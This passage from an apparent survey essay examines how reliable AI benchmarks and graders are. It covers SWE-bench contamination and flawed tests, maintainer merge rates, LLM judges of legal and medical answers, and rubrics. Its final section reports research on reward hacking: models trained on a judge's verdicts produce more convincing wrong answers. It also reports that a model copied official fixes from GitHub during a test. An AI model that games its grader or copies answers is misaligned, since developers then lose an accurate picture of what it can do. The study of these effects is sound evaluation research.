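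This shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much that raised their scores. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, measured recall more directly in a newer model. They showed Claude Opus 5.5 only the text of 67 Django issues and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that didn't already appear in the issue, and for 38 of the issues it reproduced all of them. Complete matches on more than half of the issues are hard to explain without memory, though a few short fixes may be obvious enough to guess.

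Contamination distorts results most when the tests are too strict. The pylint task's tests require the name `get_annotation`, so a model that has memorized it passes, while an equally capable model that has never seen the fix picks another name and fails.

### SWE-bench Pro

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose instructions are more detailed. Its contamination test had found fewer and milder cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix. The recommendation lasted less than five months. OpenAI's audit of Pro began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and that review found 249 (34.1%). They sorted the faults into four kinds:

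| Fault | What goes wrong | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests insist on details of one implementation | Correct patches fail |
| Underspecified prompt | The tests require something the model couldn't reasonably infer | Correct patches fail |
| Misleading prompt | The instructions contradict the tests or point to the wrong behaviour | Patches that follow the instructions fail |
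| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only part of the requested feature | Incomplete patches pass |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which the engineers judged to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. An audit that starts from failed attempts can easily miss this fault, because the incorrect patches pass the tests.

If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, 72.6% are sound. The best score at the time was 80.3%, so at least 7.7 points came from broken tasks. Low-coverage tests could explain part of this, and so could copying. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) report that a leading model with internet access during the test copied official fixes from GitHub, the site that hosts the projects, on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks.

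OpenAI withdrew its recommendation on July 8, 2026, and *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) notes that it named no replacement.

### Errors in both directions

Weak tests are a problem on SWE-bench Verified too. The SWE-ABS project wrote stronger tests for it. About 20% of the previously accepted patches from the top 30 systems failed these tests, and all 30 systems changed rank.

Suppose a system passes the tests on 375 of the 500 tasks, a score of 75%. If 20% of those passing patches are wrong and the tests also rejected 45 correct patches, the system actually solved 375 − 75 + 45 = 345 tasks, or 69%. The published score is off by only six points, although 120 of the 500 verdicts are wrong. As with generous LLM judges, errors can partly cancel in the total, but this doesn't help a developer who trains a model on the individual verdicts, which are still unreliable.

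The 20% figure is probably too high, however, because SWE-ABS derived its tests from the official fixes and sometimes repeated the original fault. Shen and colleagues examined 55 passing patches they had classified as wrong, mostly because of the stronger tests. For 32 of them, a language model judged that the issue didn't require what the failed test checked. It found a clear requirement for only six.

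### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A patch can fix an issue and still be unwelcome to maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. They also want readable code that follows the project's conventions, which ordinary tests don't measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied this gap on a small scale in its August 2025 *Research Update*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 issues from two large projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the maintainers' tests. METR staff then read 15 of the patches and judged that none could be accepted without changes.

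Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one didn't fix the issue properly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to finish a passing patch, about a third of the time the original developers had spent on the whole job.

METR ran a larger study in March 2026, this time with real maintainers. Four maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

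The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another or with their own earlier standards, so METR divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if a model's patches passed the tests on 60 of 100 issues and the maintainers would merge 20 of them, the adjusted merge rate would be 20% divided by 0.68, or 29%, which is about half the test score. The real models' adjusted merge rates were also roughly half their test scores. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24 percentage points below the test score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment.

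The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. They may have recognised some of the human fixes from their own projects' history, which would make the models look worse by comparison. The 68% is also uncertain because it is based on 47 fixes. The true rate could be between about 55% and 80%, which would put the example model's adjusted rate between 25% and 36%, and the gap would remain across that range.

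METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked 31 such patches and found that the tests rejected a valid fix on only one of 27 issues. That rate is much lower than the later audits would suggest, but METR didn't choose the patches at random. If the true rate is higher, the real gap is somewhat smaller.

The reasons for rejection matter more than the exact size of the gap. Some patches that passed the tests didn't fix the issue or broke other code, which shows errors in the tests. Maintainers rejected others only for the quality of the code, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's style. Rejections for quality alone became more common as models improved. Maintainers accepted hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but more of Opus 4's failures were about quality alone. GPT-5 had more quality problems than Anthropic's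 models.

Fixing a bug is partly an open-ended task because code quality matters too. A test can show whether a crash still occurs, but reasonable maintainers may disagree about which of two working patches is better written. Some aspects of quality, such as speed, can still be measured. *Not All Correct Fixes Run Alike* (2026) timed patches that had passed the same tests, written by four leading models and the original developers. It found clear differences in speed in up to 42% of cases. The models' ranking by patch speed was nearly the reverse of their ranking by issues solved, though with only four models this could be a coincidence.

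METR doesn't conclude from its merge study that models are incapable of writing mergeable code, because it thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The models also had only one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and revise, and they are at least a year old now. However, METR told the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. METR found that merge rates had risen more slowly than test scores, but it calls this evidence weak, and the difference largely vanished when it counted only the models that had been the best of their time.

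### Language models as code reviewers

An LLM judge is the obvious substitute for the maintainers, but the human reviewers it should imitate may disagree with each other. *Towards A Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation using an LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Google study, found that reviewers agreed poorly on whether a patch was valid, with a kappa of 0.307. They agreed much better when they shared a rubric, a list of criteria written for that one bug.

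The researchers therefore had a language model draft a rubric for each bug from the bug report and the official fix. Human experts corrected each rubric once, and a judge could then use it to mark any number of patches. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) summarises the results on 115 patches for 48 bugs in Google's own code. The human reviewers were unanimous about 70% of the time, and in those cases the judge's kappa with them was 0.75. It accepted 94% of the valid patches, and 80% of the patches it accepted were valid. Where the reviewers disagreed, kappa fell to 0.57. All the bugs were of a kind that automatic tools detect while a program runs, and criteria for them may be easier to write than criteria for a new feature.

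An older method, described by Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation*, combines several ways of judging code, such as comparing it with a reference solution or writing new tests for it. On code generation and repair, its judgments agreed with people's about as well as people's agreed with one another. However, most of the tasks used to evaluate it were much smaller than a SWE-bench issue. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) also warns that LLM judges of code can match human preferences on average and still change their verdicts when the prompt is reworded.

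Shen and colleagues tested whether current models can identify wrong patches that pass the tests. They took 90 patches that had passed the Verified tests for Django issues, and classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude models reviewed each patch without seeing the official fix, though they could run the code and write their own tests. Each model worked at several effort settings, which control how much work it does before answering.

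| Reviewer | Effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Low | 67% | 6% | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High | 45% | 6% | $0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 65% | 6% | $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | High | 49% | 9% | $0.047 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Low | 78% | 6% | $0.002 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | High | 51% | 11% | $0.008 |

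Even the best reviewer accepted almost half of the wrong patches, but review still helps a little. If one in six passing patches is wrong, 83% are correct before review, and 91% of those that Opus accepts at high effort are correct.

The results may be unfair to the reviewers, because the stronger tests for 32 of the 55 wrong patches may have been too strict. A reviewer that accepted one of these patches could have been right. Without these 32 patches, only 23 wrong ones remain, and the benefit of more effort is no longer clear for any of the three models. Two of the researchers work for Trust My Bot, a company whose software uses such reviewers, though that would give them little reason to make reviewers look bad.

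Memory may also make reviews less accurate. When Opus appeared to rely on its memory of the official fix, it accepted 71% of the wrong patches, compared with 46% in its other reviews. The patches in the two groups may have differed in difficulty, so memory isn't necessarily the cause.

These studies tested whether a judge can tell if a patch works. Judging whether a patch is good enough to merge is harder to test, because maintainers in METR's study rejected a third of their own projects' fixes. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) takes a step toward this by having a model explore the project before it writes the criteria. The resulting scores agreed with the tests and also reflected problems that the tests didn't cover. A useful next experiment would test how well such a judge predicts the decisions of METR's maintainers.

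### Replacement benchmarks

Developers have responded to the audits by repairing SWE-bench Pro and building new benchmarks. SWE-Bench Pro V2, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, came out in October 2026. After 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the tasks, Dan and colleagues repaired 391 and removed 89, leaving 642. The repaired and removed tasks made up 66% of the original benchmark, more than twice the share OpenAI had estimated was broken, but 228 of the repairs concerned only the grading set-up or the computing environment. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a requirement that appeared in the tests but not in the instructions.

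The team fixed most such faults by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. A second engineer who hadn't seen the official fix then wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the repair counted only if that solution passed. This directly checks for false negatives, where the tests reject a correct solution. After the repairs, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, including 50 of the 51 in a harder subset. The test will therefore miss most of the improvements in its successors, although it can still distinguish between weaker models.

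A task that states every requirement also says little about how a model copes with a vague request. FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, goes the other way. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how more than 20 maintainers wrote short task descriptions for their own projects, along with the conditions a patch must meet before they would merge it. They spent over 40 hours on each task. The grading combines several methods:

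- Ordinary tests check whether the code works. For complex tasks, a language model may first adapt them to the names the candidate model chose, which would solve the `get_annotation` problem.
- The candidate model's own tests have to fail on the original, faulty code, which shows that they can detect the bug.
- Scripts check that the patch doesn't touch more files or lines than it should.
- An LLM judge marks the quality of the code against the maintainer's criteria.

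A patch that misses any essential condition scores zero. In one task, the model had to route all warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 did so for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines directly. The user would see the same text either way, so no ordinary test of the program's output would have caught the problem. The maintainer still considered the direct printing a reason to reject the patch, because a later change to the function would affect only the first line.

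Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%, and Kimi K3 scored 17.7%. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the fix the project adopted, often because reviewers found further problems in that fix. SWE-bench bases its standard of correctness on fixes that projects adopted.

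Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode's accuracy, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels the previous version "Not enough info". A maintainer's idea of an essential condition can also be as narrow as any test, so a low score may partly reflect one person's taste. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) avoids public code by licensing tasks from private companies. Its best result is 38.8%, by Claude Fable 5.1, but it has only ten tasks, so each accounts for ten points of the score.

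Newer benchmarks that rely on automatic checks still have faults. Terminal-Bench 4.0 checks the state of the computer after a model finishes its work. *Veritas* (2026) ran deliberately corrupted results through the benchmark's checks and found that 6 of the 66 tasks accepted a clearly defective result. It also audited three other recent benchmarks and found 91 faults that made the scoring too lenient and 29 that made it too strict. One check in a biology task was supposed to penalise models for naming the wrong genes, but its formula counted only the right ones, so a model could list as many genes as possible without losing points.

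## Professional exams, professional work and rubrics

No test suite can check a legal opinion or advice to a patient. Headlines about a model passing the bar exam or outscoring doctors may be based on any of three kinds of task, each scored differently.

| Task | In law | In medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice licensing questions | Half of the US bar exam; a program compares the chosen letter with a key | Questions in the style of licensing exams; a program compares the chosen letter with a key |
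| Written exam answers | Essays and case solutions; an examiner gives points, usually with a model solution at hand | Free-text answers about clinical cases; physicians or an LLM judge check a list of criteria |
| Professional work | Research memos, drafts and advice; lawyers compare two versions or check a list of criteria | Replies to patients' and doctors' questions; an LLM judge checks criteria that physicians wrote |

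Good performance on multiple-choice questions is weak evidence of good performance on essays. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites an experiment in which help from GPT-4 raised law students' multiple-choice performance by 29 percentile points but did not improve their essays.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers. GPT-4 scored 158 on the multiple-choice half and 140 on the written half, for a total of 298. Most states that use the exam require 270.

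A percentile also depends on the comparison group, and the organisation that runs the bar exam publishes no official percentiles. GPT-4's top-10% figure is consistent with a chart from a February exam in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February failed it in July, so they are easier to outscore. A later re-evaluation compared the same GPT-4 score with a different group.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
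|---|---|---|---|
| February test takers | 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
| July test takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time test takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last two rows are estimates that assume scores follow a bell curve. In every row, GPT-4 did much better on multiple choice than on the written half, where it scored 140, slightly below the average of about 144 for first-time test takers.

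The written score of 140 is also less certain than the multiple-choice score. Anyone with the answer key can check the multiple-choice result, and GPT-4 got 75.6% of the questions right when that test was repeated, against 75.7% originally. Official essay graders use a scoring guide for each question and first practise on the same 30 essays until their marks agree. GPT-4's essays were instead marked by lawyers on the research team, who compared them with unmarked samples of good answers from Maryland. Independent lawyers later marked some of the essays without knowing who wrote them and were no harsher, but they weren't trained bar graders either. If the true mark were nine points lower, GPT-4 would still pass, but its written score would drop from the 42nd percentile of first-time test takers to the 24th.

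### One answer, marked 1, 7 and 8

Trained examiners with an official scale can disagree far more than that. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, held a mock Thai bar exam with three essay questions on partnerships and companies. Three examiners wrote the questions and reference answers themselves, so no language model could have seen them in training. The test takers were 42 students and practitioners and, unknown to the examiners, eight language models. The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the people 12.0. The best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each scored 20, one point below the best human.

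All three examiners and 26 LLM judges then marked the same 15 answers. Each had the question, the model answer and the official grading regulation. The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to Cohen's kappa but can handle more than two graders. Alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for three leading LLM judges.

Nearly all of the difference came from three answers to one question:

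| Answer | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 |

The first answer reached the right conclusions but never named the section of the code that decides the case, an exception for people who deal with a company in good faith. Under the regulation, a right conclusion earns 0 or 1 if the reasoning is "unusable" and 7 or 8 if it is "good", but the regulation doesn't specify which label applies when a decisive section is missing. All three LLM judges noted the omission in their explanations, so the disagreement was about how many points to deduct for it.

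On the other 12 answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the LLM judges, which is practically the same.

Of the 26 LLM judges, 22 gave the three disputed answers an average of 5 or more, and none consistently marked them as low as examiner A did. Akarajaradwong and colleagues point out that the usual way of choosing a judge makes this worse. If a developer picks the judge that agrees best with a panel, and two of the three panel members are lenient, a judge that shares the strict view won't be chosen. Averaging the examiners' marks has a similar effect. The first answer averages 5.3, a mark that no examiner gave, and the LLM judges look very accurate because they gave it 5.5 or 6.

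The evidence is thin, since all 15 answers came from five test takers and the dispute came from one examiner being strict on one legal point. The examiners' true alpha could be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.7. But the case shows that examiners can disagree on a mark even when the standard was set in advance.

### German law exams

German law students write long opinions on a set of facts. The opinions are marked from 0 to 18, and the pass mark is 4. Nagl reports a mock exam in which 15 or 16 people marked each of 15 scripts, using the model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest marks for the same script were 6.47 points apart on average.

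Part of that spread is careless or inconsistent marking, but part comes from the task itself. Under German constitutional law, an examiner may not mark a different solution wrong if the student defends it with weighty arguments. Examiners also may not punish the same error twice when later steps follow from it. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, includes both rules in its judge's instructions. According to Nagl, one of its creators, the judge's marks correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human reviewers' marks. They differed most on presentation and on results reached by a different route from the model solution's, so telling a judge to accept alternatives may not be enough.

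In *GradeLegal*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models as graders of 87 student scripts, of which 16 were answers to a public law mock exam and 71 were take-home papers on a criminal law case. The table shows how closely two OpenAI models agreed with the human marks, measured by weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more heavily than small ones.

| What the grader saw besides the case and the script | GPT-5, criminal | GPT-5, public | GPT-5.1, criminal | GPT-5.1, public |
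|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Instructions and sample solution | 0.39 | 0.79 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Instructions and points scheme | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| All three | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

For GPT-5, the points scheme helped more than the sample solution, as marking schemes did for olympiad proofs. Its 0.91 in public law equals the agreement between the course instructor and human assistants who had the scheme. This is a strong result, but the test covered only 16 answers to a single case. The later GPT-5.1 got worse with the same help, so a developer can't assume that a grading set-up will work as well with another model.

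The figure for criminal law may be lower for several reasons. Those papers are about four times as long and cover more issues. Research assistants, not the instructor, marked them. A legal expert wrote the points scheme afterwards, so it may not match the weights the markers had in mind.

The same group later used LLM judges at scale. *GPBAM* (Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues, 2026) has 32 LLMs write full opinions on 81 public law cases and takes the median score from three LLM judges, which are given the model solution. Scores ranged from 4.8 to 76.4 out of 100. As a check, the team also submitted the model solutions, which scored 100, and solutions to the wrong case, which scored 0. The judges can therefore recognise a perfect answer and an irrelevant one, but distinguishing a 60 from a 70 is much harder, because the human marks they would have to match differ by several points in that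 range.

### What remains of the ground truth

The Thai examiners graded against a model answer and a regulation, both fixed in advance. From these they could tell whether a conclusion was right, but not how many marks to deduct for a missing citation, and the mark depended mostly on that deduction. An essay exam is therefore partly a ground-truth task and partly an open-ended one, and a single mark combines the two.

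One response to disagreement over marks is to keep it in the data. Nagl recommends accepting a range of marks where several are defensible, and cites a study in which judges chosen for their agreement with a single forced label performed up to 31% worse. The more common response is to write a more detailed standard.

### How a rubric works

A rubric replaces one large judgment with many small ones. Suppose someone writes that their 70-year-old father's face has started to droop and his speech is slurred, and asks whether he should lie down. There are many good replies, but a doctor could list what matters in them:

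| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance at once | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Explains that this may be a stroke | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Asks the user to note when the symptoms began | 4 | No | Yes |
| Uses plain language | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests giving aspirin before a doctor has seen him | −8 | No | Yes |

The score is the sum of the points divided by the highest possible total, 20. Reply A gets 16 points, or 80%. Reply B gets 20 − 8 = 12 points, or 60%. Two graders who disagree about which reply is better overall will probably still fill in the last two columns identically.

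But the result depends on the weights. If the doctor had set the aspirin penalty at 3 points instead of 8, reply B would score 85% and win, even with the graders' verdicts unchanged.

Writing good criteria is slow. According to Nagl, experts spent about three hours on each task in *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal practice, including the time to write its rubric. *PLawBench* also scores answers by dividing points earned by points available. It uses Gemini 3 Pro as the judge because, of the models compared, its scores best matched those that three legal experts gave to a sample of answers.

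### HealthBench and GDPval

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is the best-known benchmark of this type. It contains health conversations, most of them synthetic, and 262 physicians wrote criteria for what the replies should contain or avoid. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion separately. The first scores ranged from 16% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 60% for o3.

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians check replies against 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed these 60,896 judgments. At least two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

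The usual measure of the grader is macro F1. For each verdict, "met" and "not met", F1 is calculated from the grader's correct uses of that verdict (TP), its wrong uses (FP) and the cases where it should have used that verdict but didn't (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so a grader can't score well by always giving the same answer. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be only about 0.43.

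GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 for agreement with physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.698 for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, and 0.672 for the physicians themselves when each is compared with the others. On these criteria, an automatic grader agrees with a physician about as well as another physician does.

However, the test covers only part of the benchmark. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench's criteria to Google's AI-written search summaries, 85% of the criteria were each specific to a single conversation, and only 15% were the shared ones that physicians had checked. *MeditronFO* found Gemma more lenient than GPT-4.1 on the specific criteria and stricter on the shared ones. No single correction can therefore convert one grader's scores into the other's, and two HealthBench scores are comparable only if the same model graded both.

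Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. Consistent strictness or leniency among physicians explained very little of the disagreement, and so did the choice of criterion. Physicians mostly agreed on clearly good and clearly bad replies and split on borderline ones. Missing information in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Evaluators could therefore reduce disagreement a little by writing fuller scenarios, although missing information accounts for only about 3% of the variation.

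GDPval, also from OpenAI, covers a broader range of professional work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations based its tasks on their own work. A task might ask for a report or a spreadsheet and include the files needed to produce it. Instead of scoring with a rubric, other experts from the same occupation compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. Each comparison takes over an hour. In the first results, from September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the human expert in just under half of the comparisons.

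OpenAI also trained an automatic grader to make these comparisons. *GDPval* (2025) reports that the grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. The two rates are close, but even the experts' agreement was not high. If ties are rare and wins are evenly split, the rates correspond to kappas of about 0.32 and 0.42.

### Checking one criterion at a time

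A rubric is meant to split grading into small checks that each come close to having a known correct answer. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested this with RuVerBench, a set of 2,458 checks. Each check pairs one criterion with either a research report (about 7,000 tokens on average) or the full record of a coding agent's work (about 49,000). Two groups of people independently labelled every check and agreed on 90.4% of them (kappa 0.81), and the team resolved the rest.

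The scores are balanced accuracy, here out of 100, so guessing gives 50.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 94.5 | 90.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.6 | 72.3 |

The best judges were about as accurate as the annotators, which is much better than LLM judges do on whole essays. Some cases are still difficult. In one, a coding assistant refused a user's request to paste a secret key, but cited an internal rule that its instructions told it to keep hidden. Asked whether the assistant had avoided revealing its instructions, the judge wrongly answered yes because the refusal was correct.

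RuVerBench includes only criteria that people can clearly judge as met or unmet. It excludes those that were matters of taste, combined several conditions or depended on missing information. About 6% of the original criteria were too ambiguous or impossible to verify. The scores therefore measure how well judges apply clear criteria, and judges will probably do worse if a developer's criteria are vague.

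### Judges that make the same mistakes

Taking a majority vote among several judges can remove some of the remaining errors if the judges err on different items. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time. If all three fail on the same items, the majority is right 90% of the time, no better than a single judge.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that different automated judges often make the same errors. In September 2026 they had several judges check 5,003 combinations of an answer and a criterion, drawn from seven benchmarks with human verdicts. Three judges were inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Another, called Jev, returns only a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no explanation. Where Jev was wrong and most confident,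 the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent.

The researchers also simulated a cascade, in which the cheap system, Jev, decides the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the rest to a language model. Even with the cut-off chosen in hindsight, the cascade was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. More expensive language models made the same errors. The cascade mainly saves money, since the language models cost between 16 and 325 times as much as Jev.

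Some of these shared errors may not be mistakes, because the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria left out, such as overlooking small slips in a learner's essay. On graded scales the judges agreed with one another more than with the raters, and on most of those benchmarks they gave lower marks than the raters did. If all the judges apply the criteria literally and none has seen the convention, a vote among them can't recover it, just as 26 judges didn't recover examiner A's view of the Thai answer.

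Voting does help with errors that judges don't share. In *GradeLegal*, the lowest mark from three mid-sized open models agreed better with the criminal law examiners than the best of the three did alone (kappa 0.49 against 0.34). Weak graders have more random errors to cancel, and taking the lowest mark may have offset some leniency. An evaluator can check whether judges share errors by marking a sample by hand and seeing whether the judges make mistakes on the same items.

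### Where the disagreement goes

Supporters of rubrics can claim that rubrics combine the two kinds of evaluation. The task stays open-ended and any good answer can earn full points, but each point depends on a check that is close to right or wrong. There is also good evidence that rubrics improve agreement between graders. In one study in Nagl's survey, GPT-5's marks for US law exams correlated with the professors' marks at 0.66 to 0.80 without a rubric and at 0.78 to 0.93 with the professor's own. In *WebDevJudge* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), human experts' agreement on which of two websites better met a request rose from 65% to 92% when they had a rubric.

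Most of that rise in agreement came from ties. With ties excluded, the experts agreed 91% of the time without a rubric and 95.5% with one, so the rubric mainly gave them a common rule for when two websites are equally good. Before they had the rubric, their verdicts matched the original users' votes only 53% of the time with ties counted. Increasing agreement among experts doesn't necessarily bring their verdicts closer to those of the people who asked for the website.

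The objection is that a rubric moves the disagreement from grading to writing the rubric, where nobody measures it. In the stroke example, one doctor alone chooses between −8 and −3, and all the disagreement is about that choice. A list of criteria can also miss what an expert sees at once. Nagl describes a Polish study in which a model wrote three judgments for a public-procurement exam. The official committee failed all three for fundamental errors and gave them between 8 and 37 points out of 100. An LLM judge with the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis gave them 85 to 90.

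*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against rubrics. The researchers had a model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality, then asked practising lawyers to judge them. The rank correlation with the intended order was 0.91 when the lawyers compared answers in pairs, but 0.15 when they scored the same kind of answers with rubrics. Nagl points out that the prompts made the weaker answers worse in every respect, which favours judging by overall impression, and that nobody had first tested the rubrics on marked answers. Real answers more often differ in what they cover, and a rubric should be better at catching those differences. Even so, 0.15 is so low that an evaluator shouldn't trust a rubric merely because an expert wrote it.

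The objection seems right about weights and fatal errors, but weaker about individual facts. Once someone has decided that mentioning an ambulance counts, graders can check whether a reply does so. A rubric also makes that decision visible, so another expert can dispute it, which isn't possible with a bare mark of 7. But published agreement figures usually cover only how a finished rubric is applied, and leave out disagreement about what it should contain. Evaluators could measure that disagreement by having two experts independently write rubrics for the same tasks and checking whether the models rank in the same order under both.

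## When models are optimised against the scorer

Remeli and Hardt found that a judge that makes many mistakes can still rank models correctly, but nobody had trained the models in their study to score well with the judge. The mistakes may stop cancelling out once a developer trains a model on the judge's verdicts, or tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score. Both methods favour a model whose wrong answers are the kind the judge is more likely to accept.

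The generous judge from the earlier example, which accepts 90% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, gives a model with 20% accuracy a score of 50%. To reach 90% by getting better at the task, the model would have to answer every question correctly. It could also reach 90% with no gain in accuracy if its wrong answers became plausible enough for the judge to accept 90% of them. Training that rewards only the score would reward both changes equally.

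### A model trained on its own verdicts

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026) measured how large this effect can get. In each round of training, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K, then judged them without a reference answer. Training used pairs of answers to the same problem, one accepted and one rejected, to make the model more likely to produce the accepted answer and less likely to produce the rejected one.

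Alongside training, a program compared the model's final answers on 1,319 separate test questions with the answer key. The judge had no access to the key and training did not use the results, so the model could not learn to satisfy this check. After two rounds, the judge's pass rate had risen from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy had stayed at about 0.20. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model could solve almost all the problems.

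The new wrong answers were shorter and tidier than the old ones, but their arithmetic was still wrong. When Zhou rewarded agreement with the answer key instead, the pass rate hardly changed and accuracy rose by three points, so rewarding the judge's verdicts had inflated the pass rate.

Other judges accepted the same wrong answers, although the model had never trained on their verdicts. The table shows the share of wrong answers that each judge accepted.

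| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Panel: Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from the mildest of three runs. Averaged over all three, the panel's rate rose from 44% to 65%. The panel was already a poor judge before training, and training made it worse. Using the panel's verdict as the reward didn't help either. The share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41% to 73% for the panel, and from 56% to 85% for Qwen3-14B, which wasn't on the panel. MathArena's jury of three was much more reliable, but the models it graded had presumably not trained on its grades.

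The size of the effect owes a lot to the set-up. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer in a fixed format without reasoning first. If a is the model's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers the judge accepts and M the share of right answers it rejects, then:

pass rate − accuracy = (1 − a)F − aM

The gap cannot exceed 1 − a, the share of questions the model gets wrong. At 20% accuracy the limit is 80 points, and the observed gap was 74. When the models could reason first, they got 76% to 88% of the problems right and the gap was only 9 to 13 points. Chance also affects the result. In five runs with Gemma 3 12B as both candidate and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three and didn't rise in the other two.

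Selection can inflate a score without any training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and submitted one that it judged correct. With a single program per problem, the share it judged correct was 20 points higher than the share that passed the hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points. Lu and colleagues found that a weak judge can be useful as a filter, but here the larger choice raised the share of submitted programs that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%.

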